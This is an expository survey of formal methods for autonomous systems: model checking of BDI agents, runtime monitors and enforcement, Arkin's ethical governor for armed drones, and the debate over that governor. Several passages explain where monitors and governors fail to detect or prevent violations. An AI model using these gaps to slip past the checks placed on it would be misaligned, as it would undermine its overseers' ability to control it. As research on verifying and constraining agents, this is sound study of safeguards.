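# Runtime Monitors and Ethical Governors Alongside Design-Time Model Checking

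## Checking an agent before it runs and while it runs

Model checking and runtime monitoring both check whether a computer system follows a rule. Before anyone uses the system, a model checker automatically searches every possible run of a program, or of a model of the program, to see whether a stated property always holds. A monitor runs alongside the system, reads what it does, and reports whether it has kept or broken the rule. Some monitors also block or replace an action that would break the rule. Both belong to formal methods, the part of computer science that describes systems in mathematical logic so that engineers can prove things about them.

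Over roughly the past two decades, researchers have applied model checking and runtime monitoring to ethical and legal rules for machines that choose their own actions, such as pilotless aircraft, care robots, cars and, lately, agents that run on language models. One line of work begins with the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin proposed for armed robots, a component that stands between a robot's choice of action and its execution. In another, researchers mostly from Liverpool and Manchester write the ethical rules into the decision-making program itself and prove before deployment that the program follows them. Such a proof covers only what the model includes, and real systems are often too large to check in full and meet conditions that nobody modelled. The main question in using the two techniques together is how much the proof still guarantees in those cases and what a monitor adds to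 it.

### Model checking a BDI agent

A robot's position, speed and fuel pressure vary continuously, so there is no finite list of situations to search. Engineers therefore often split the software. A conventional control system handles the continuous part, such as holding a course, and a separate program makes the occasional large decisions, such as which course to hold. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes satellites built this way. An intermediate layer converts a thruster's fuel pressure reading into the fact "a thruster is broken" and passes only that fact to the decision-making program. That program can have few enough situations for a computer to check them all.

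The decision-maker in this work is a BDI agent, a program that chooses its actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a stored piece of information about the agent or its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal that the agent is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of things to do. *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Dennis and Webster, gives an example. If the agent's goal is to eat, and it believes that it has money but no food, it takes on the goal of going to the shop, buys food, takes on the goal of going home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. BDI agents appeal to verifiers because, unlike a neural network, the program contains the reasons for each choice in a form that people can inspect.

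The checker for such programs is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extension of an existing tool for Java. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes its design. AJPF runs the agent's own code on a special virtual machine that can return to earlier points in a run. Wherever the run could go more than one way, for example because a sensor might or might not report an obstacle, AJPF follows one branch, then returns to the fork and follows the other. If it finds a run that breaks the property, it gives the programmer that run as a counterexample. If it exhausts the branches without finding one, the property holds for every run. Testing cannot give that assurance because it only samples the runs. Theorem proving is another way to get it, but usually takes an expert and a lot of manual work.

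Verifiers write the property in temporal logic to make it exact. The sign □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment from now on". AJPF adds operators for the agent's contents, and the most important here is the belief operator B. The formula B *f* is true at a given moment exactly when *f* follows from the beliefs then in the agent's store, whether or not *f* is true outside the computer. An ordinary safety proof establishes □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace this with □B¬bad, meaning that at every moment the agent believes nothing bad is happening.

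A small example shows how much is lost with that change. A robot searches rubble for a survivor, and the verifiers proved □(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)), which means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. The robot can satisfy this formula and still drive away from someone its sensors missed. To prove that it will actually find the person, the verifiers had to add three assumptions: the robot detects a person exactly when the two share a grid square, the robot is always in the square where it believes itself to be, and the person does not move. Under these assumptions, the stronger theorem can be proved on a three-by-three grid. The proof fails without the assumption that the person does not move, because the robot and the person might keep changing squares and never meet.

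Fisher and colleagues defend the restriction to beliefs on two grounds. First, nobody can write a precise model of the real world, so a theorem about outcomes could never be certain. Second, people judge human pilots in much the same way. A pilot who weighed all the available information and competently made the safest choice has behaved safely, even if the information was wrong. On this view, verification should rule out an agent that picks an option it believes to be dangerous. That seems right as an account of blame, but the safety of people under the aircraft also depends on whether the agent's beliefs are accurate. Fisher and colleagues accept this and leave the accuracy of the beliefs to a separate analysis by other means.

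### The most ethical plan available

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied the method to ethics in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. They proved that a particular BDI agent never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it takes the least bad one. "Knows" here means the belief operator B, so the guarantee holds only relative to the agent's beliefs about its plans.

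*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier account of the work by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, explains the mechanism for an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. The agent's normal plans obey the Rules of the Air, and the designers assume those plans are ethical by default. The agent asks a separate route planner for new plans only when no normal plan applies or the ones it tried have failed. Each new plan comes with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate, and an ethical policy ranks those concerns by gravity for the current phase of flight. Between two plans, the agent prefers the one with fewer violations at the highest rank where they differ, so one violation at rank four outweighs any number at rank three.

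In the scenario that the group model-checked, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a turn to the right, the agent turns right, and the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2);
- make an emergency landing, which risks breaking the 500-foot rule (rank 2), hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and hitting an aircraft (rank 4);
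- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4).

The agent turns left. When the intruder matches that turn too, the agent heads for base, since the emergency landing carries the same rank-four risk plus others. One of the verified formulas is □(B concern(φ3) → B others_violate({φ3, φ4})), where φ3 is the concern about objects on the ground and φ4 is the concern about aircraft. It means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates φ3, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried violates φ3 or φ4. Each of the four concerns had one such formula. AJPF let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so it covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and visited 54 states.

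The theorem is valid but narrow. The policy records only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly, so a scratched wing counts the same as a wrecked aircraft. The labels are a larger worry because the group wrote them by hand, along with the rest of the planners for these scenarios. A wrong label would give the agent a false belief without invalidating the proof. Dennis and Fisher (2018) found the same gap across the ethical reasoners they surveyed in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. The case studies either used very simple means of gathering evidence or took the facts from an oracle, a source that supplies them in the right form.

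A proof that the agent follows its policy does not establish whether the policy is good either. In a second scenario in the earlier paper, the brakes fail on a runway. The text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the gravest outcome and damage to the agent's own aircraft as the mildest, but the code listing reverses these ranks, apparently by mistake. Under the paper's definition, an agent using the reversed ranks would follow its policy perfectly by continuing straight towards the manned aircraft. A model checker would catch the mistake only if someone wrote the property from the text rather than the code.

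Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a failure of this sort from their own laboratory. They had programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The house was on fire and dark, and people needed light to get out. The model assigned +10 to people being safe and −1 to turning on the lights, because they used electricity. Since the lights were a means to the escape, the principle ruled them out and the house did not evacuate, even though every entry in the model had looked sensible.

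Their remedy is to check particular scenarios as well as conformity to the policy. For the smart home, they check that it always evacuates in a fire, whatever else is true. For the aircraft, the 2016 work included an emergency landing with four possible sites: a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty public road and an empty field. The group checked every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only when the empty field is unavailable. These checks test the policy against a human judgement about the right answer, so they cover only scenarios that somebody thought of.

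### Where a proof in advance runs out

A model checker cannot search the real world, so it uses a description of it called an environment model. The satellite and rescue studies use a deliberately crude one, in which any combination of the possible perceptions may arrive each time the agent acts. This assumes very little about how the world behaves, which makes the result strong, but checking takes a lot of computation.

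If an agent has *n* perceptions that can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs at each step. Four perceptions give 16 inputs per step, and so 16⁵ = 1,048,576 input sequences over five steps. A fifth perception would raise that to about 33.6 million. Many sequences lead to the same situation, which the checker explores only once, so the workload is usually far below the number of sequences. It still tends to grow exponentially as the designer adds variables, which is called state explosion.

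In the satellite example from Dennis and colleagues, checking took much longer as the number of possible perceptions grew. With two perceptions and no thruster failures, the checker visited 33 states in 10 seconds. With eight, including a failure of any of three thrusters, it visited 16,609 states in an hour and 18 minutes. The team also verified, in 2,890 states, that the satellite reaches its position despite repairable failures of one thruster. Adding the conditions for the other two made the problem too large to set up in reasonable time. These times are from an early-2010s laptop. Faster hardware could check larger problems, but each added perception would still double the number of possible inputs at every step.

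Model checking found cases that simulation and testing had missed, such as a thruster that reports a new fault just after a successful repair, or a fault report that arrives after the agent has abandoned the manoeuvre. The programmers added plans to handle them.

Engineers usually keep the search manageable by leaving perceptions out of the environment model, but this runs into the other limit of proof in advance, which is that the proof holds only where the environment model does. The one-thruster theorem gives no guarantee if a different thruster fails. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between the design-time model and the world the reality gap. An event that the environment model had ruled out is an assumption violation. After one occurs, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees anything about what happens next, and the operator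 cannot detect the violation from the theorem. Detecting it requires monitoring at runtime, and engineers can have a monitor check the proof's assumptions as well as the rule.

### Monitors and their verdicts

A running system produces a trace, the sequence of events or states in one run. Runtime verification uses a component called a monitor to check that trace against a formal property, either during the run or afterwards from logs. The monitor uses some memory and processor time, but as Luckcuck points out, it is usually much simpler than the system it checks, and engineers can often reuse the specification they wrote for the model checker.

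Unlike a model checker, a monitor observes only the beginning of a run. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) therefore defines a monitor as a function from finite traces to three verdicts. The verdict is *satisfied* if the property holds however the trace continues, *violated* if it fails however the trace continues, and *undecided* otherwise. Once a monitor has returned *satisfied* or *violated*, no later event can change the verdict.

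A common way to compute the verdict is to rewrite the rule after each event into what remains to be shown. The verdict is "satisfied" if nothing remains and "violated" if what remains is impossible. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give a machine-checked proof that this method produces exactly the right verdicts, provided that the monitor can recognise every formula that is always true or always false. They add that full recognition can be slow and that practical monitors often recognise only some of these formulas. In bad cases the rewritten rule can also grow exponentially, a smaller version of the state explosion problem in model checking.

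The kind of rule determines which verdicts a monitor can reach. Every violation of a safety property ("this never happens") shows at a definite point in a trace. A liveness property ("this happens eventually") cannot be violated by any finite trace. For a care robot in the home of a resident who has just fallen, "never share data without consent" is a safety property, and "eventually alert the nurse" is a liveness property. "Alert the nurse within five minutes of the fall" is a safety property, because a violation shows once five minutes have passed without an alert.

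| Minute | Event | Never share data without consent | Eventually alert the nurse | Alert the nurse within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The resident falls | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | The robot sends a video of the fall to a relative, with no consent on file | violated | undecided | undecided |
| 5 | The deadline passes without an alert | violated | undecided | violated |
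| 7 | The robot alerts the nurse | violated | satisfied | violated |

The consent rule is a safety property, so once the monitor detects the breach at minute two, nothing the robot does later can undo it. If the robot had followed the rule, the verdict would have stayed undecided for as long as the robot ran, because the next message could always break the rule.

By contrast, the monitor can confirm "eventually alert the nurse", as it does at minute seven, but can never report a violation. If the robot had not called by minute 500, a call at minute 501 would still have satisfied the rule. This monitor is useless to a resident on the floor, because it cannot raise an alarm when the robot fails to call.

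The deadline solves this problem. Each minute without a call changes the remaining requirement from "within five minutes" to "within four", then "within three", until no time remains and the rule is impossible to keep. Every violation can now be detected at a definite point, so the timed rule is a safety property by definition. However, somebody has to choose the deadline, and the timed rule is stricter, since a call at minute seven satisfies only the open-ended rule.

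A monitor can never reach a verdict on some rules, such as "every fall is eventually followed by an alert". Amjad and colleagues show that no finite trace settles a rule of this request-and-response form. Whatever has happened so far, the agent could still respond to every fall, which would keep the rule, or leave one unanswered forever, which would break it. A model checker can handle the same rule, because in a model with finitely many states an endless failure to respond shows up as a loop, which the checker can find.

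Monitors, like BDI agents, are also limited by what their sensors report. If a camera misses a fall, the trace does not include it. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes how standard monitors can return a final verdict of satisfied or violated that the full trace would not support, because they treat facts they cannot see as false. The paper proposes recording "known to be true" and "known to be false" as separate entries, so that a missing entry counts as unknown. The extended monitor stays undecided in these cases, which avoids unsupported verdicts but gives the operator fewer answers.

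### What a monitor can enforce

Runtime enforcement is monitoring that also blocks, replaces or adds actions so that the property holds. Its theory comes from computer security. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) concludes that a monitor that sees each action just before it takes effect, and can only halt the program, can enforce nothing beyond safety properties. Such a monitor must decide from the trace so far. A violation of a safety property occurs at a definite point, so the monitor can halt the program there. With other properties, a trace that looks bad may still end up satisfying the property, so halting could stop a run that would have complied, and the monitor could wait forever if it doesn't halt.

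A halting monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. On the care robot, it can enforce the consent rule by detecting the request to send the video, finding no consent on file and stopping the robot before the data leave the house. But the stopped robot then fails to call the nurse. The monitor cannot enforce the five-minute rule, though that too is a safety property, because time keeps running after the robot stops.

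Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended the theory in *Edit Automata* (2005) to monitors that can suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action. Such a monitor's output must always obey the rule, and if the program's own actions already obey it, the monitor must leave their effect unchanged. In the care robot's trace, the monitor would drop the video at minute two and let the robot carry on. Just before minute five, with no alert yet sent, the monitor would send one itself. If the robot had already sent one, the monitor would have done nothing. Suppression is often enough to enforce a prohibition, a rule that forbids an action in given conditions, but an obligation, a rule that requires an action, generally needs insertion.

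Ligatti, Bauer and Walker also showed that monitors of this kind can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose that whenever the robot unlocks the medicine cabinet, it must eventually lock it again. No monitor can ever return a verdict on a rule of this request-and-response form, but a monitor can enforce it by holding back the unlock command and everything after it until the lock command arrives, then releasing the whole batch. The commands that reach the motors therefore obey the rule. This method suits a database, which can keep a half-finished transaction in memory, but not a robot, which cannot take out the pills while the cabinet stays locked and so may never reach the step of locking up. The theory assumes that the program keeps issuing commands while the monitor withholds their effects, and physical tasks seldom allow that.

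Model checking covers every run of a model, while a monitor covers one run of the real system. For the unmanned aircraft, the checker examined every order in which the agent could try the three emergency plans before any flight, but the model included only those plans and one intruder that could appear or vanish. An onboard monitor would follow only the current flight and might detect a breach too late to prevent it. However, it could take account of a second intruder missing from the model, as long as the sensors detected it and someone had written a rule that applied to it.

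## Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots

Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, credit Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor for robots. He designed it for armed robots that might one day choose their own targets. The governor would check each attack just before the robot carried it out, and block any that would break the international laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions, or the mission's rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are a military force's own orders about when, where and against whom it may use its weapons.

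The US Army Research Office paid for the work. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, describes a three-year project to survey opinion on lethal robots and to build an "artificial conscience" for one. Arkin published the design in 2007 as a 117-page technical report. He called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in its conclusions, which Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan followed the report with a working prototype of the governor.

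In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin bases the case for a governor on the expectation that robots could behave better in battle than human soldiers, though not perfectly. He cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% of them said they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily, and 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. A robot would not act out of anger or revenge, and because it would not need to protect itself, it could hold its fire until it had confirmed its target. The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short, but not that robots would do better. Arkin presents that as a hypothesis and lists large unsolved problems, including telling combatants from civilians and putting international law into a form that a machine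 can use. Critics doubt that machines could apply that law at all.

Support was mixed in the project's own opinion survey. Of the respondents, 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, which is roughly what a governor would let it do. But 56% found it unacceptable for such a robot to take a human life. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

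### A gate in front of the weapons

Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, compares the engine to the robot's reactive controller, the layer of software that turns sensor readings directly into behaviour. The ethical governor keeps that behaviour within ethical limits. The analogy is loose, because Watt's governor adjusted the engine's speed continuously, while Arkin's either blocks an attack or permits it, sometimes with a different weapon or point of aim.

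The robot also has a deliberative layer, a slower planner that works out missions and routes. The governor comes after both layers, just before the actuators that move the robot and release its weapons. It requires information about the proposed attack and the relevant evidence, but not about how the robot chose the attack, so a governor could in principle be added to a controller that nobody can inspect. In the BDI agents of Dennis and colleagues, by contrast, the ethical policy helps to select the plan.

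Arkin's full architecture adds three safeguards to the governor. Designers would write ethical limits into the robot's behaviours from the start, so that the governor would be a second check. An ethical adaptor keeps a running score, labelled guilt, which rises when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted. As the score rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons in stages, starting with the most destructive. Before the mission, a responsibility advisor requires the operator to read and accept every rule that authorises lethal force.

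The governor's task has a short formal statement. Let ρ be the response that the controller proposes, and let U be the set of unethical lethal responses. The governor's output is then

g(ρ) = ρ if ρ is not in U, and g(ρ) = ∅ if ρ is in U,

where ∅ is the null response, in which no attack takes place. A later version also lets the governor substitute an acceptable alternative. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker would call this suppression, and it suits an armed aircraft better than it suits many robots, because a drone that has not fired can simply fly on.

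### From perception to constraints

A check begins when the controller proposes to attack a target. An evidence generator turns the proposal, the sensor data, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "the target is within a kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". A kill zone is an area where commanders have authorised attacks. The generator posts the assertions to a shared store, the evidence blackboard, and recomputes them for each new proposal. The satellite's intermediate layer did the same kind of translation from data to assertions.

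The most important assertion is that the robot has "discriminated" the target, meaning that it has identified the target as legitimate. In the design, the perception system gives each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty λ. Before the mission, the commanders set a threshold τ for each class. If λ falls below τ, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.

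The governor then fetches the active constraints from two databases. Long-term memory holds prohibitions that apply on every mission, chiefly those from the laws of war, and changing them requires a two-key authorisation. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which include obligations as well as prohibitions. Each constraint is a record with a fixed set of fields. The one that protects cultural property looks like this:

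- **Type:** prohibition
- **Origin:** laws of war
- **Active:** yes
- **Brief description:** cultural proximity prohibition
- **Full description:** a text saying that no one may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science
- **Logical form:** TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Another field, the classification, groups the constraints. The governor uses only the logical form in its reasoning. The descriptions are there so that an operator can see why the robot did not fire.

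The logical form uses propositional logic, in which assertions are true or false and combine through words like AND. It has no equivalent of the temporal operators □ and ◇. A rule about the order of events, such as "warn before firing", would work only if the evidence generator supplied an assertion like "the robot has given a warning". Arkin and colleagues also chose not to use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They thought the requirements and prohibitions in the laws of war were clear enough without it, and that it would be more useful in areas such as healthcare.

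Two-valued logic carries the same risk here as in the standard monitors described earlier. If the cameras and maps do not show a nearby mosque, the blackboard will not record that the target is near a cultural landmark. The prohibition then presumably evaluates to false, as it would if there were no mosque, and so does not stop the governor from allowing the attack.

### When the governor permits an attack

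The rule for deciding fits on one line:

attack ⇔ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

Here D means that the robot has identified its target with enough certainty. F₁ to Fₘ are the active prohibitions, and all of them must be false. O₁ to Oₙ are the active obligations, and at least one must be true. P means that a search has found a proportionate way to attack. The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility.

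If any part of the condition fails, the governor sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the component that connects the controller to the actuators. The permitter replaces the attack with a non-lethal action. In the prototype, the aircraft resumed its mission. The governor also reports the failed constraint to the planner, so that the planner or a human commander can look for another course of action. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, a separate branch of the governor reclassifies that person as a noncombatant, and the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

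One of the prototype's obligations, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", works in practice as a permission. The governor only examines attacks that the controller has already proposed, so if the controller proposes no attack on a convoy, the governor does not add one.

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain that they wanted a licence of this kind, rather than just the absence of a prohibition, because they were concerned with responsibility. The operator has to tick a box for each obligation before the mission, so every attack traces back to a rule that someone wrote and someone else accepted. An operator may override the governor but must explicitly take responsibility for doing so, and the robot may never set a rule aside by itself.

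Because the robot needs an obligation to attack, it holds its fire if whoever writes the rules forgets one, even where the commanders wanted an attack. With no obligations in memory, it cannot attack at all. A forgotten prohibition is more dangerous, because the robot may then attack someone or something that the law protects.

### The search for a proportionate attack

In the laws of war, proportionality means that an attack must not do more harm than its military purpose justifies. Arkin's group combined this rule with the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect, which kept the lights off in the smart home example, excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Walzer's version also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths.

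The prototype puts this into practice as a search over weapons and release positions:

1. Choose the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. Go through every release position from which that weapon would do so, and discard any that violates a prohibition.
3. For each remaining position, estimate the damage to buildings and the number of casualties, and keep the position with the lowest total.
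4. If that total is acceptable for a target of this importance, attack from there. If it is not, or if no position was lawful, move to a less effective weapon and repeat.
5. If no weapons remain, report failure, and the governor blocks the attack.

A small table determines what counts as acceptable. Military necessity is the importance of destroying the target, rated from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Arkin, Ulam and Duncan invented the table's entries for the demonstration and described them as purely hypothetical.

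| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 4 | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 5 | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |

The table never overrides a prohibition. Even at level 5, step 2 rules out any position from which the blast would reach a hospital. The table is the only protection for civilians not covered by a specific prohibition, and it sets no limit for the most important targets. Arkin's governor counts the harm, unlike the ethical policy of the BDI aircraft, but it relies on someone to supply the numbers.

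The pseudocode that accompanied the 2009 prototype went straight from "optimize proportionality" to "engage target", with no branch for a failed search, although in the surrounding text the governor blocks the attack in that case. The later version by Arkin and colleagues adds the missing branch. As with the reversed ranks in the runway scenario, a model checker would have found the error if someone had specified the right property. In this case, the property is that the robot attacks only after a successful search.

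### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's mission simulator. A simulated fixed-wing drone flew a set route to find and attack enemy units, which it could engage only inside two kill zones. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs. No high-priority targets were in the area, so military necessity stood at level 2. The team had the controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to evaluate.

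In one scenario, which the team modelled loosely on a real event, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposed an attack. The evidence generator posted that the drone had discriminated the target, that the target was in the kill zone and that it was near a cultural landmark. This evidence triggered the cultural property prohibition, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

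The governor reached the intended outcome because its designers had already decided that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The prohibition's text mentions buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and charity, and historic monuments, but not cemeteries. Given the designers' label, the logic was trivial. With a different label, this prohibition would not have stopped the attack.

In the other scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy in the second kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The attack as first proposed violated no prohibition, and the obligation to engage convoys applied, so the governor went on to the search. It rejected one release position for a GBU-12 because the blast would have damaged the hospital, which the laws of war protect. No specific prohibition covered the apartment building, but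 damaging it would have exceeded the collateral damage allowed for this target. The search then found a position that spared both buildings. The governor permitted the attack, although it might have killed the people in the taxi, because no release position would have avoided all civilian casualties and level 2 allows a low level of collateral damage.

It is doubtful that this was the least harmful attack available. The published search starts with the most effective weapon, looks for the position where it would do the least damage, and stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. The prototype's invented figures gave the GBU-12 a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and a danger radius for civilians of 2,000 feet. A Hellfire had a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. By the published steps, the search would have stopped at the bomb without evaluating the missile, which might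 have spared the taxi but would probably have failed to destroy the convoy. Commanders could reasonably disagree about that trade-off, but a procedure presented as following the principle of double intention ought at least to compare the two weapons.

These runs show that the parts of the governor work together and that it makes the intended decisions in cases its designers chose. They show very little about how it would perform on a battlefield. The simulator supplied the identity of whatever the drone observed, and Arkin and colleagues concede that identifying targets accurately is beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expect machines to surpass people at it eventually. Winfield and colleagues note that Arkin's proposal was not tested on real robots.

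The project offered no formal proof of the governor either, although other researchers later proved properties of a different one. A proof for the decision rule alone would have been easy, because ten assertions have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false, and a computer can check them all in an instant. But like the theorems proved for the BDI agents, this one would be about beliefs. It would establish that the robot never attacks when its own evidence shows that a prohibition applies. The evidence generator and the damage estimates are harder to verify, and an error in either could kill people even if the decision rule worked correctly.

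### A governor for patients and caregivers

Shim and Arkin later adapted the design from military to medical use in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. Their robot sits in on sessions between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can take away control of the facial muscles, and caregivers may misread a blank face. The robot is meant to step in when the conversation goes wrong and someone's dignity is at risk.

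The governor still turns perception into assertions and checks them against stored rules, but most of the rules now concern the patient's conduct. Four prohibitions cover yelling, foul language, interrupting, and staying withdrawn and silent. Two obligations require the patient to remain until the session ends and everyone to stay safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes, and the rule fires when the voice stays above that average by a set margin for a set time. The time limit serves the same purpose as the five-minute deadline for calling the nurse.

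When a rule fires, the robot intervenes instead of blocking an action as the military governor would. For example, it might turn its head to the patient and say "Let's calm down now". If several rules fire together, safety takes priority, and the robot does not repeat an intervention that has already failed with that patient. This is weaker than strict runtime enforcement. The military governor controls the weapons, so it can guarantee that the aircraft does not launch a forbidden attack, but the robot cannot guarantee that a patient will stop shouting.

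An expert in occupational therapy reviewed the rules and asked that safety take priority and that the robot not blame patients. In *Intervening Ethical Governor* (2017), Shim describes the next step, a version on a humanoid robot. The researchers recorded staged interventions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. The interviews give some idea of how older people judge the robot's behavior, but the interviewees were not patients in a difficult session.

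## The dispute over whether a governor can apply the laws of war

Software can block an attack that a stored rule forbids, but Arkin's critics doubt that anyone can write the laws of war as such rules. Some also fear that a governor would make armed robots look safer than they are.

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, compares a robot with the soldiers who would otherwise do its job. He thinks even an imperfect robot will save civilian lives if it breaks the laws of war less often than soldiers do, and that armies might then have a moral duty to use it. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which argued against such weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), had earlier claimed that there was a similar duty to use precision-guided bombs in cities.

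His best argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, even if it understands the situation no better than the soldier does, as long as the army is willing to lose it. An army with only a few expensive robots may be tempted to let them defend themselves.

Arkin also expects robots to avoid the human tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs under stress, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also report crimes that soldiers keep quiet about. In the survey of troops in Iraq that Arkin cites, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

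### What a veto can make worse

The governor can only withhold force and never add an attack, so it seems unable to make the robot's conduct worse.

If the robot's cameras miss a mosque, the governor lets through an attack that the robot would have made anyway, so the error does not make the robot behave worse than it would without a governor. But a robot that behaves better with a governor can still fall short of Arkin's standard, the human soldier, who might have noticed the mosque.

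The argument fails when the robot is defending someone. Suppose gunmen are firing into a crowd from the steps of a mosque. The prototype's rule on cultural property forbids an attack on any identified target near a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the shot and the gunmen keep killing. The law lifts a building's protection when fighters use it for military purposes, but the rule's logical form has no such exception. A human operator could override the governor if the radio link worked and there was time. Treating the robot as expendable doesn't help here, because people's lives are at risk.

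Arkin's governor can also change the controller's choice of weapon, not just veto it. Because its search starts with the most effective weapon, it could replace a proposed Hellfire missile with the much larger guided bomb, which would put more civilians in danger.

A governor may also change how often commanders use robots. Suppose it halves the civilian deaths per mission, and commanders who trust it order three times as many missions. Total civilian deaths then rise by half. Arkin lists a lower threshold for going to war among the objections he has to answer.

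In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman argue that the governor's name encourages misplaced trust. They borrow the term "wishful mnemonic" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for program labels that describe what a researcher hopes the code will do. Their main example is Arkin's "guilt" score, which they compare to a thermostat that cuts off the heat. They suggest "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name for the governor, and worry that politicians and officers will believe that robots have a conscience. They give no evidence that the name has affected any decision to deploy a weapon, though it plausibly could.

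Arkin proposes addressing the risk of hasty deployment with a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, followed by gradual introduction in narrow situations alongside human soldiers. This plan would limit the risk as long as governments followed it. He opposes an outright ban as premature and probably unenforceable, although he says he would accept one if international society wanted it.

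### Telling civilians from combatants

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that this often means understanding people's intentions, for example to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy, and that a robot could not do so even with a compliance mechanism. A driver who speeds up when approaching a checkpoint may be attacking, or may have panicked at the sight of guns. A governor reads only the assertions on its evidence blackboard, so some other part of the robot would have to work out the driver's intention.

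Sharkey and Suchman objected in 2013 that cameras and infrared sensors might show that something is a human but little else. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, so this objection is now weaker. Their other objection, about the definition of a civilian, still stands. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and an earlier convention relies on common sense. Neither gives a programmer a test to code, and in many wars the fighters wear no uniform.

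The Israeli Harpy, a weapon already in use, loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, looks the signal up in a database and attacks if the signal is not friendly. Even a perfectly accurate database would not show whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft battery or on the roof of a school.

Arkin sees no fundamental scientific barrier to identifying targets accurately, and says that existing law already forbids the use of autonomous weapons until they can adequately distinguish combatants from civilians. The certainty threshold in his design partly guards against misidentification, because a robot that estimated its uncertainty accurately would rarely fire at people out of uniform. But if the robot assigns high certainty to a wrong identification, the target passes the threshold and the governor has no independent way to check.

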